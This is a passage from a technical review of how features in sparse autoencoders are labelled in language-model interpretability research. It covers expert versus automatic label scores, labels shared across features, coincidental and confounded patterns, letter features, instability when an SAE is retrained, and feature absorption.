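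Three experts and three reversed verdicts are too few to show how common anchoring is or how much damage it does. Kim and colleagues still recommend showing people the evidence before the labels, which takes almost no extra effort. Neuronpedia puts the label first, at the top of the page. Readers who want to judge a label for themselves can scroll past it to the examples and write down a guess before reading it.

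### Careful labels with poor scores

Labels that people write themselves are harder to assess. Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked automatic labels for 50 features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, had generated these labels using Claude Haiku 4.5. A label had to cover most of the feature's activations, be short, still apply in edge cases, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the output.

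By these demanding standards, 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the feature's input when the feature seemed to be mainly about the output. Three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words to describe times and dates in announcements of formal events. Only two were factually wrong, including the label for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".

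Human experts then wrote labels for features in the same SAE, using Neuronpedia's test box and steering. Parkhamchuk and Payne scored these labels on 27 features, alongside labels from Delphi and their own agent, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Detection measures whether a judge model can use the label to predict which texts activate the feature, and fuzzing measures whether it can predict which marked tokens do.

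| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts scored 27 points lower than Delphi on detection and 16 points lower on the average of all three scores, and they had the best score on only one of the 27 features. The post's summary lists 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the first is a detection score and the other two are averages.

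Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the judge could not use careful labels, although the simplest explanation is that the experts wrote worse ones. By Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria, the human labels were better because they covered weak activations, edge cases and effects on the output. Covering these makes a label longer and harder to apply as a rule for sorting texts.

Feature 1 is good evidence for the second explanation. Delphi's label, "so far", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Anything that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's, so the judge should still have recognised every text containing "so far". The extra phrases could have caused false alarms, but only if "thus far" or "to date" appeared in many of the texts that didn't activate the feature. It seems more likely that the judge misapplied the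 longer label.

Other cases are less clear. For feature 7, the expert's label was about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. It scored 30.5% on detection, which is below chance, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. The judge may have misunderstood the label, or the label may fit the made-up sentences used in manual tests but fail on ordinary text. For feature 11, the expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This label scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. The judge may not be at fault here, because the label describes what comes next, while the test measures how well a label predicts when the feature fires.

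The embedding scores also weakly suggest that the judge contributed to the experts' lower scores. Kim and colleagues describe this kind of score as a numerical measure of how similar the label and the texts are in meaning, with no judge model involved. The experts were less than two points behind on it. But the agent and Delphi tied on it, so the measure may be too crude to separate good labels from bad ones.

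Two other studies gave people the judge's task. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated GPT-5 mini's task for 30 features and matched its answers 97.3% of the time. Agreement that high is easy to reach if most answers are "no", and the correlation between the human and machine scores was only 0.74. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used machine-written labels to predict whether features in a medical search model would fire on 30 passages. Their combined answers were right for 27 of them, but the features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores.

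So people can use machine-written labels about as well as a judge model can, at least for features with good labels. Neither study tested people on long, careful expert labels. Researchers could test this directly by giving the 27 expert labels to human judges and to a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels would be at fault if both still scored near 58%, whereas much higher scores would mean the problem was the original judge.

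Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest, tentatively, that many features may have no accurate one-sentence description. This would help explain why even the best scores fell from 91.6% for features that fire mostly on one token to 76.7% for those that fire on many. It doesn't explain the experts' low scores, because the experts averaged only 70.0%, against Delphi's 89.5%, on the five features with the most concentrated firing, where a good label should be easiest to write.

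### One label for 101 features

An accurate label may still not distinguish one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined labels that Samuel Marks and colleagues had written by hand for their work on feature circuits. The 722 labelled features, from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, have only 235 different labels. (The paper's separate counts for the two models add up to slightly more than 722.) About 82% of the features share a label with at least one other, and 101 are labelled "plural nouns".

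McCann expresses the ambiguity in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If n_a features share label a, and there are N features in all, the average uncertainty that remains after reading a label is:

H(F | A) = Σ (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, leaving 2.85, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven features. The label "plural nouns" leaves 6.7 bits.

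These figures make the problem look worse than it is for most readers. The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" come from two models and at least 18 places inside them, an average of fewer than six per place. Anyone looking at one of them on Neuronpedia already knows the model and the layer. The collection is also unrepresentative, since its most common labels are mostly about singular and plural nouns and verbs. The ten features labelled "she" are a better example of real ambiguity, because they all come from the same place in the model.

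McCann expects different features to share a label even more often when the labels are automatic, but did not measure this. Exact repeats may instead be rarer, because some automatic labels run to dozens of words and two long labels are rarely identical. Such labels could still fail to distinguish features in practice.

An ordinary detection score cannot reveal the problem. If two features fire on the same texts and have the same label, they get the same score, however high. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score, which tests whether a label fits its own feature better than it fits similar ones. For a feature f with label E, it works as follows:

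1. Find the k features that fire on the texts most similar to f's. Similarity here is the number of texts on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
2. For each such neighbour g, collect m pairs of texts. In each pair, t⁺ activates f but not g, and t⁻ activates g but not f.
3. Give a judge model the label and ask how likely f is to fire on each text.
4. Count how often the judge gives t⁺ the higher probability, and average over the neighbours.

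In symbols, where J is the judge's probability:

S_disc = (1/k) Σ_g P[ J(t⁺, E) > J(t⁻, E) ]

Suppose f fires on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in other scientific writing. The label "plural nouns" fits both texts in every pair, so the judge can only guess and the score is about 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" should score much higher. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that the score takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score. The paper reports no results from using the score. The score also can't separate two features that fire on exactly the same texts, and only their effects on the output could do so.

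McCann's less demanding alternative is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems a bad idea to me. The score of a "plural nouns" label would drop from 0.95 to about 0.009, far below that of a useless label that no other feature shared. Rewording the label as "nouns in the plural" would restore the full score without adding any information.

A label shared by several features can still be true and sufficient for its purpose. For the acronym "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues needed to know only that three features stood for a word beginning with D. Separate labels would have added detail without changing the explanation. McCann accepts that some sharing may be harmless, for instance when a model represents the same concept in several layers. If the claim is that a model uses information about plural nouns to choose a verb, it may not matter which of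 several features carries that information. But it matters a lot to someone who plans to ablate one feature, and they should use the feature's number to identify it.

Short labels leave out details, which may be a more serious problem than several features sharing the same label. Nearly three quarters of the labels in the collection have three words or fewer. The annotators added notes to 70 features, and 39 of these notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". One feature is labelled just "plural nouns", which leaves out the doubt in its note: "mainly in PPs, object position. not sure if spurious". (PPs are prepositional phrases, such as "on the tables".) The annotator had apparently noticed that the nouns tended to follow prepositions but could not tell whether the feature depended on this or the examples just happened to look that way.

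## How can a label rest on a coincidence?

A pattern like the one the annotator noticed among the plural nouns can mislead in two ways. In a chance coincidence, a few examples happen to share a property that has nothing to do with the feature, and a few more will probably break the pattern. In confounding, two properties go together throughout the corpus, the collection of texts that supplies the examples. More examples from the same corpus will have both properties, so they can't show which one the feature responds to.

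### How many patterns fit by luck

Suppose a feature's k examples were independent random texts, and a labeller looked for anything they had in common. If a property such as "mentions a date" is true of a share p of all texts, it is true of all k examples with probability p^k. With H such properties to consider and N features to label, the expected number of false patterns that fit every example is:

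N × H × p^k

With N = 16,384, as in the SAE that Kim and colleagues studied, and an H of 100 purely for illustration, the formula gives:

| Share of texts with each property (p) | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | almost none | almost none |
| 0.3 | 4,000 | 10 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 51,000 | 1,600 | 1.6 |

Sixteen false patterns among 16,384 features is about one per thousand, so chance is a minor problem if the properties are rare and the examples independent. It is a bigger problem for someone who searches the whole SAE for a feature about deception, for example, because the search will turn up the features that match by chance. False patterns probably also do more harm when a feature has no real pattern for the labeller to find instead.

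The formula assumes that a pattern must fit every example, but labellers are rarely so strict. At p = 0.1, if fitting four out of five examples is enough, the number of false patterns rises from 16 to about 750. If three are enough, it rises to about 14,000, nearly one per feature.

H is 100 for a reader who lists 100 properties before seeing any examples and considers no others. A reader who looks first and then names a pattern is effectively choosing from everything they could have noticed, including subject, tone, grammar, sentence length, punctuation and first letters. Labels containing "or" add many more candidates, because 100 properties give 4,950 pairs of the form "X or Y". If X and Y are independent and each is true of 10% of texts, the pair is true of 19%. With five examples, these pairs alone produce about 20,000 false patterns, more than one per feature, but with 20 independent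 examples they produce almost none.

A label can rest on a coincidence because of the statistical problem of multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper reproduces the effect with BERT, an early Google language model, after giving it random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of the model's activity correlated with whether the review was positive, although the model had learned nothing.

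A standard correction removes those correlations, but it requires knowing how many hypotheses there were, and nobody counts the patterns a reader would have accepted. The correction also doesn't remove every such artefact. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that labels for SAE features got similar automatic scores whether the underlying model was trained or random.

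People find patterns in random text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, annotated 29 sets of ten random sentences, mixed in with sets that strongly activated parts of BERT. The annotators didn't know which sets were random, and a pattern had to fit at least three of the ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in four of the random sets (14%), and only one did in another 11 (38%). Across all the sets, one annotator averaged 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

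With H = 100 and p = 0.1, about seven patterns would fit three or more sentences in a random set of ten. The annotators must therefore have considered fewer patterns than the illustration assumes, or been stricter than their own rule required.

### Why twenty examples can count as far fewer

The estimate for 20 examples is reassuring only if the examples are independent. They may not be, partly because the same text can appear many times in a corpus. If nine of the 20 are copies of the same notice, there are only 12 distinct examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) took examples from Neuronpedia, removed duplicates, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing, and kept up to 12 unique examples per feature. Removing duplicates this way still leaves near-copies, such as two adverts that differ only in the price.

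The examples may also repeat a single word. EleutherAI looked for GPT-2 features that fire on a few particular tokens regardless of context. It selected features with no more than 20 different tokens among the top 80% of their activations, then placed each token among 19 random ones and checked whether the feature still fired. A substantial share of the features in early layers passed this test. If such a feature fires only on "short", all 20 examples will contain a word that starts with S, has five letters and describes size, so they are no better than one example for testing whether the feature responds to a given property of the word.

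Examples chosen because a feature fires most strongly on them are less independent than they look, because they share whatever makes it fire unusually strongly. That may be more specific than what makes it fire at all. Suppose a feature fires on any advice about selling things, and slightly more strongly when the advice names a particular shop. Nearly all its top examples will name a shop, and the label probably will too.

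EleutherAI found that labels based on the top-activating examples were narrow and scored worse than labels based on examples from the whole activation range. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, also found that top examples often produce concise labels that describe those examples accurately but miss the rest. However, some labels based on the whole range were too broad to be meaningful. Kim and colleagues took five examples from each quarter of the activation range, or 20 per feature.

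*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Templeton and colleagues' own automatic ratings, the median firing of the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The post compares naming a feature after its top examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". One commenter suggested weighting each firing by its activation, because strong firings affect the output more. That is a reasonable way to describe the feature's effect on the output, but it would not make the label a better guide to when the feature fires.

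Top examples can also come from a small pool of unusual texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues represented each sentence by BERT's final vector of 768 numbers and treated each number as a neuron. They took the ten top sentences for each neuron, which gave 7,680 places. When the sentences came from the question-and-answer website Quora, only 4,551 different ones filled these places, and the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons.

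Several neurons consequently seemed to respond to nested quotation marks. These are presumably rare on Quora but common among the outliers, and p in the formula should be their share among the texts that can realistically become top examples. But outliers don't fully explain BERT's misleading patterns, because the patterns persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences.

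### A feature named after a shop

Feature 62551 is one of about 262,000 features in an SAE for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B. In *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a blog post that compares labelling methods, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the feature from its top five examples. The label describes parts of the word "Redbubble" or "common function words" and punctuation in instructions about Redbubble, a website for selling printed goods.

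The top three examples are about making money on Redbubble. But the fourth looks like a honey shop's FAQ page, the seventh is a note about a bug fix, and the eighth is an article about Veerappan, an Indian bandit. So the label does not fit at least three of the top eight examples, including at least one of the five it was based on.

Luck of the kind in the formula is an unlikely explanation, because three random texts would almost never all mention a subject as rare as Redbubble. The three texts may not be independent, since guides to making money on the same website tend to resemble each other. The feature may respond to something less obvious that these guides share with the article about the bandit, such as a type of sentence. Or Redbubble may be one of several unrelated things that activate it. More examples from across the activation range would help decide between these explanations.

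The post's own method, baez, uses a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activity at the peak of each example, and a language model then writes a label from the descriptions. The resulting label is broader, about product listings and selling guides. It fits the honey shop but not the bug fix or the bandit.

The post reports a test of three labelling methods on 40 randomly chosen features: baez, a variant of baez, and the method based on five examples. The labels came from each feature's top five examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the labels to try to tell the examples ranked 6th to 15th from snippets that activated other features. All three methods scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing. In a separate comparison, about 40% of the labels were closer in meaning to texts from other features than to texts from their own feature.

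Forty features from one SAE are too few to say much about other SAEs. The scores are also surprisingly low. Delphi's labels scored about 85% on detection in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, which used the same family of tests on a smaller model. The post suggests that labels based on top examples fail on weaker ones, and feature 62551 fits this explanation. But if a feature fires thousands of times, its 6th to 15th strongest examples are still very strong, so the labels would have to fail just below the examples they were based on. The post also allows that a fault in the tests could have produced the scores.

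### When more examples don't help

Confounding can make a label wrong even when the label is based on 20 fully independent examples. Suppose a feature responds to the letters "coff", and 99% of the words containing those letters in a corpus are forms of "coffee". There is then an 82% chance (0.99^20) that 20 random examples will all be about coffee, and the label will probably be "coffee". If the share were 100%, even a million examples from that corpus would fit the label. Only texts that contain "coff" but aren't about coffee, or the reverse, can show which property the feature responds to. These can come from another corpus or be written for the purpose.

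Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a feature like this in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B. Its automatic label was "references to coffee", but it also fired on "coffin". When they gave the model a sentence about people at a funeral lowering something, it continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the feature, it used "casket" instead, so the feature's effect on the output also matched the spelling. Another feature, labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts, also fired on other words containing "mor".

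A feature in layer 18 with almost the same label doesn't have this problem. It fired on German and Japanese texts about coffee, and the Japanese text doesn't contain the letters "coff". A reader who saw only English examples about coffee could easily mistake the two features for duplicates.

Confounding can also arise when a word has two senses. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences fired just as readily on a photographer's "perfect exposure". Ronge and colleagues note that the label might be wrong or the feature might combine several concepts. They chose their examples to illustrate problems, so the examples don't measure how common those problems are. Similarly, a feature that seems to represent reasoning could be responding to cue words such as "therefore".

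Bolukbasi and colleagues described the same kind of error in 2021, before researchers used SAEs widely. They searched several collections of text for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. On Quora, these were questions about what a song means. In Wikipedia passages, they were sentences about events that began with a date, such as one about an air battle in 1940. In novels, they included sentences about characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

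Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons (80%), compared with 14% of random sets, so chance can't explain most of the patterns. But they also found one in 27 of 33 sets (82%) of top sentences for random directions in BERT's activity, even though we have no reason to expect a random direction to stand for songs or dates.

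Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences about similar things have similar vectors, so those farthest along any direction are often neighbours and tend to share a subject. Each collection also occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along the same direction are therefore one group of neighbours on Quora and another in novels. The pattern in each group is real, but it comes from a cluster of sentences in that collection rather than from the neuron.

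In many cases, picking the collection with the highest activations would not show what the neuron is for, because the activation ranges of the top ten sentences overlapped in 38% of comparisons between two collections. In these cases, different patterns came with similar activations.

Some relationships between BERT's neurons and particular words did hold in all four collections of sentences, but far fewer than appeared in any single collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues also split the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from the lowest group to the highest. Within a single collection, this was true of 23–30% of the combinations of word and neuron, against 1.7% by chance. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9%, which is still far more than chance would produce across all four.

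### Do SAE features have the same problem?

SAEs are supposed to separate concepts that neurons mix, so their features might keep the same meaning across corpora. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested this by searching Gemma 2 SAEs, each with about 131,000 features, for features that predict whether a question is answerable. The search used 2,000 questions about short passages from the SQuAD dataset. The best features in layer 31 were right about 80% of the time on other SQuAD questions, while a linear probe reached about 90%.

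Chance does not explain this result. If none of the features had anything to do with answerability, the best of 131,000 would reach only about 55% on 2,000 questions. Several of the features also did well on equations with missing values, and a few did well on another set of questions about passages, but they did badly on yes-or-no questions. A researcher who labelled one of them "unanswerable question" after studying SQuAD would have had strong evidence for the label, but it would have failed elsewhere.

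Layer 20 had better features for some of the other datasets, but the search on SQuAD had not found them. The linear probes also transferred inconsistently, so the problem isn't limited to SAEs. A dataset can also contain shortcuts. The unanswerable yes-or-no questions came from pairing a question with the passage for a similar one, so a feature that detected mismatched pairs would look like a general detector of unanswerable questions.

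The corpus can even determine whether a feature has any examples to label. Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text. When the text was split into pieces of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never fired. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, 5% never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training text, 1% never fired, even with 256-token pieces. They suggest that this SAE had learned more features specific to its training data than a version with 16,000 features.

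The text used to train an SAE also affects which features it learns. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* studied a direction in the activity of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Earlier research had linked this direction to refusing requests. An SAE trained on the Pile could not express it as a few interpretable features, but one trained on chat data did better. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) found that SAEs trained on text unfamiliar to the model learned different features depending on the random starting point of training, and that this was clearer with instruction data than with web text. If Neuronpedia has no label for a concept, the reason may therefore be the SAE's training text, and the model may still represent the concept.

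Some features keep their meaning across corpora. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B related to hallucination, the production of unsupported statements. Its label came from RAGTruth, a dataset about hallucination, but also fitted the feature's top examples in the text used to train the SAE. GPT-5 then used the label to predict the feature's activation on 24 new RAGTruth cases, and its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the real values. This is evidence that the label did not fit by chance. But the new cases came from the same dataset as the label, so the evidence against confounding is the label's fit to the SAE's training text.

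## What happens when a feature responds to spelling?

Some features respond to letters, and for them a label about spelling is correct, even though examples that all start with the same letter look like a coincidence a labeller should ignore. Labellers often miss these patterns. Even when they find one, the feature may not fire on some words that fit the label, because SAE training rewards such gaps.

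### Features for letters

Chance can't explain a first letter shared by 20 different words, even if one token in ten starts with that letter.

Chanin and colleagues found two features for the letter L in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L", and its examples on Neuronpedia include "LC", "LIFT" and "Louise". Feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and its examples include "la" in the middle of the South Slavic word "naplaćuje" and "li" at the end of the name "Søli". Neither word starts with L, but the tokenizer splits each into pieces, one of which does. A correct label for this feature is therefore "tokens starting with l", not "words starting with l".

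Two features that divide a concept between them are an example of feature splitting. To detect it, the team trained a probe on the best feature for a letter, then added the next best features one at a time. If an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of the split. The second feature raised F1 by about 0.08 for L, but no extra feature made much difference for N. This kind of splitting doesn't make labels unreliable, because a short label can state the rule each feature follows.

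Letter features can also affect the model's answers. Researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a token and asked for its first letter, then switched off the feature for the correct letter and set the feature for another, randomly chosen letter to its usual strength. With the best SAEs, in layers 7–9, this shifted much of the probability to the new letter on average, but the edit worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others.

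A feature can also respond to several letters at once. In the SAE that Kim and colleagues studied, feature 13143 fires on "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 fires only on "state". Each feature's automatic label was accurate on its own. The second feature's label, for example, was "references to 'state'". One of their experts concluded that the first feature covers words starting with "sta", except "state", but the exception became visible only when the expert compared the two features' examples.

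Features can also respond to how a token ends. Feature 36 in the SAE that Parkhamchuk and Payne studied fires on tokens ending in "u". Its automatic label, "short substrings", may describe many of those tokens, but it omits the "u" and would fit many other features equally well.

### Why labellers miss them

A labelling model reads tokens, so it can notice that "la" and "li" start with the same letter only if it has learned their spelling. Chanin and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B was good at naming a token's first letter, whatever the token's length, but was worse at spelling out longer tokens in full. If larger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree, they should find a shared first letter more easily than a shared ending. Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude from the "u" feature that current models struggle to find letter patterns in a few examples.

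The format of the examples may also matter, because a labelling model that receives whole passages can describe their topic, tone or grammar instead of a shared letter. Methods that list the most strongly activating tokens separately, as np_max-act-logits does, should make shared spelling easier to notice.

People can see the letters but tend to read for meaning. One of the three experts in the study by Kim and colleagues said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones, even though the software marked recurring surface patterns in the examples. The experts rarely gave the verdict for a missed surface pattern, which the study calls "Missed Syntax", and the classifiers trained on their verdicts then gave it at very different rates:

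| Expert | Features judged by hand | After the classifier labelled the rest | Share of all 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 70 | 0.4% |
| Second | 6 | 1,187 | 7.2% |
| Third | 4 | 820 | 5.0% |

The last two columns give very little evidence of how often labels miss spelling. Each classifier was trained on only three to six examples of this verdict. It also had no access to the spelling, because its inputs were scores for the labels, measures of how much the labels agreed, and statistics about the feature's activations.

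The hand verdicts are better evidence. They give a share of 13 out of 279, or about 5%, and the share in the reference set is about 7%. Neither sample was random, so these shares may not hold for the whole SAE.

Kim and colleagues themselves say that the distinction between a missed surface pattern and a missed context is unreliable. This may be partly because spelling and topic often go together. Words starting with "cardio", for instance, are mostly about the heart, so one expert could say that a label missed the letters and another that it missed the medical context.

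### Spelling features when an SAE is retrained

A spelling label can correctly describe a feature that exists only because of the random values one training run started from. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's layer 7 activations, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting values. They then checked which features of one SAE reappeared in the others.

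Two features counted as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, with a match in 5% or fewer.

Automatic labels for the two groups used different words. The team had Qwen3-32B label the features, kept the labels that scored above 0.7 on detection, and counted certain words:

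| Word in the label | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

Typical labels for unstable features were 'the substring "wr" at the start of words' and an equivalent label for "Tro". A typical label for a stable feature was 'the phrase "no longer" and related negated continuations'. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the labels alone with 88% accuracy, in a test with equal numbers of each.

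Nearly two thirds of the features with "substring" in their labels were stable. The word appeared in the labels of about 740 of the 6,547 stable features and about 400 of the 1,020 unstable ones. A spelling label is a reason to check whether the feature reappears in another SAE, but it isn't enough to dismiss the feature.

Unstable features also had little effect individually. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the SAE's copy of GPT-2's activity and to GPT-2's predictions.

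The study suggests that these features are more than noise. Individually, unstable features from different SAEs pointed in different directions, but as a group they covered much the same region of the model's activity. This is possible because different sets of directions can describe the same region. The region had fewer dimensions than the one covered by the stable features.

The team reproduced this with artificial data in which some of the true directions lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the other directions almost every time, but a given feature for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. This shows that the explanation could work, but it may not account for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

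If the explanation is right, the model may well represent a group of word beginnings together, without representing "wr" separately. The label "fires on tokens starting with wr" could then accurately describe a feature in one SAE but still be a poor guide to how the model organizes spelling.

Longer training reduced the problem, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE mattered more. SAEs with the older penalty on total activation had fewer than 1% unstable features, but they reconstructed the model's activations less accurately than most other types. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero, had 5–12% unstable features.

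### Why doesn't "starts with S" fire on "short"?

Even a sensible, useful letter feature may fail to activate on some words with that letter, for no obvious reason. Letters are a good subject for studying this because a program can check how a word is spelled.

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few worked examples, each consisting of a token, the words "has the first letter:" and the answer. Each prompt ended with a new token and no answer. They recorded the model's vector at this token, before the model had to reply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. In each SAE, they took the feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's, which gave 26 first-letter features per SAE. Usually one feature, or at most a couple, stood out clearly for each letter.

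Adjusting the number of active features didn't bring any SAE up to the level of the probes. The best average F1 came from SAEs with about 25–50 active features per token in the first half of the model and about 50–100 in the second half. The best number also varied by letter, and for a rare letter like Z it was the lowest available.

Some of the words that a spelling feature misses activate a different feature instead. Feature 6510, the "starts with S" feature, does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085 fires instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word, so anyone looking at its examples would reasonably label it "short".

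Feature 1085 also carries the information about the letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the model's activity as feature 6510 normally does.

Two ablations tested whether the model used the part of feature 1085's direction that lay along the probe's direction. The team measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating feature 1085 on "short" had a far larger effect on this difference than ablating any other feature. When the team removed the part along the probe's direction and repeated the experiment, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model had been getting the S in "short" from a small component of a feature that seemed to be about the word.

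In absorption, the specific feature fires in place of the general one and also carries the general one's direction. The general feature's failure to fire comes from how the SAE divides the language model's knowledge into features, not from a gap in that knowledge.

Neither label would warn a reader, because "starts with S" omits the exception for "short", and "short" omits the letter. Feature 1085's promoted tokens probably wouldn't reveal the letter either, because the feature's cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S direction means that this direction accounts for only about 1.4% of its squared length. A researcher who ablated feature 6510 to see whether the model uses first letters would find no effect on "short", and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the letter there.

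The pair "sta" and "state" looks like another case of absorption. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the "state" feature carries the information about "sta", so their examples show only the gap. By default, their software offered experts only pairs of features with a cosine similarity above 0.40, so a pair as different as "starts with S" and "short" might never have appeared. Absorption may therefore not be rare, even though the experts' sessions ended with only 18 to 57 features in the category for arbitrary splits.

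### Why training rewards the gap

The cause is the penalty on active features. Suppose a is the direction for "starts with S" and b is the direction for everything else about the word "short". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. When the model reads "short", its vector contains a + b, and an SAE can copy this exactly in two ways:

- **Two features:** one for a and one for b, each with an activation of 1. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2.
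- **One merged feature:** its direction is (a + b)/√2, which has length 1. The length of a + b is √(1² + 1²) = √2, so the activation must be √2. The penalty is about 1.41.

The merged feature lowers the sparsity penalty by about 29% on every occurrence of "short", and the reconstruction is just as accurate. On other words that start with S, the general feature fires as before, so the penalty and accuracy stay the same. An SAE with a merged feature and a "starts with S" feature that doesn't fire on "short" therefore gets a better training score than one whose features match their labels.

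Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which absorption can be partial. The general feature's encoder direction is a − δb, where δ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. Its activation on "short" is 1 − δ, so it doesn't fire there when δ = 1, but its activation on other S-words is still 1. The feature for "short" supplies the missing δa by adding b + δa to the reconstruction.

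Their penalty does not include the length of the decoder direction, so on "short" it is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. The penalty that Templeton and colleagues used does include the length, so it would be 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to √2. Both penalties fall with each step towards full absorption.

A small experiment shows that training does find this solution, which the proof alone doesn't establish. The team made artificial data from four directions at right angles and trained an SAE with four features on it. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE learned each one perfectly. The team then changed the data so that the second direction occurred only with the first, just as "short" occurs only with "starts with S".

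The SAE stopped activating the first feature whenever the second was present. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post about the same experiment, the merged feature fired at 1.42, about √2.

In that experiment, the general direction was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%. The general feature therefore missed a fifth of the cases it should have covered (a recall of 0.80), but it never fired wrongly. Its top examples would all fit the label, and reading more of them would never reveal the missed cases.

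When the strength of the general direction varied, its feature sometimes fired weakly on the absorbed cases, at about 0.2 instead of 1, which is called partial absorption. On Neuronpedia, a partially absorbed word would appear among the weak activations, if at all. Absorption was weaker when the specific direction sometimes occurred without the general one, but a stronger penalty could make it complete again.

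TopK SAEs have no penalty on total activation, but they also show feature absorption. They can use only a fixed number of features per token, so merging two features makes room for another.

Each exception needs a feature for that word, and a larger SAE has room for more of these. This fits the results from real SAEs, where absorption was more common with greater width or fewer active features per token. *Feature Hedging* (2025) also says that absorption gets worse with width. It mainly covers a different problem, which correlated features cause in narrow SAEs, so choosing a smaller SAE isn't a simple solution.

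### Measuring absorption

The absorption rate that Chanin and colleagues introduced works as follows for each letter:

1. Find the main feature or features for the letter, allowing for splits such as "l" and "L".
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate how much ablating each active feature on those tokens would reduce the model's score for the right letter.
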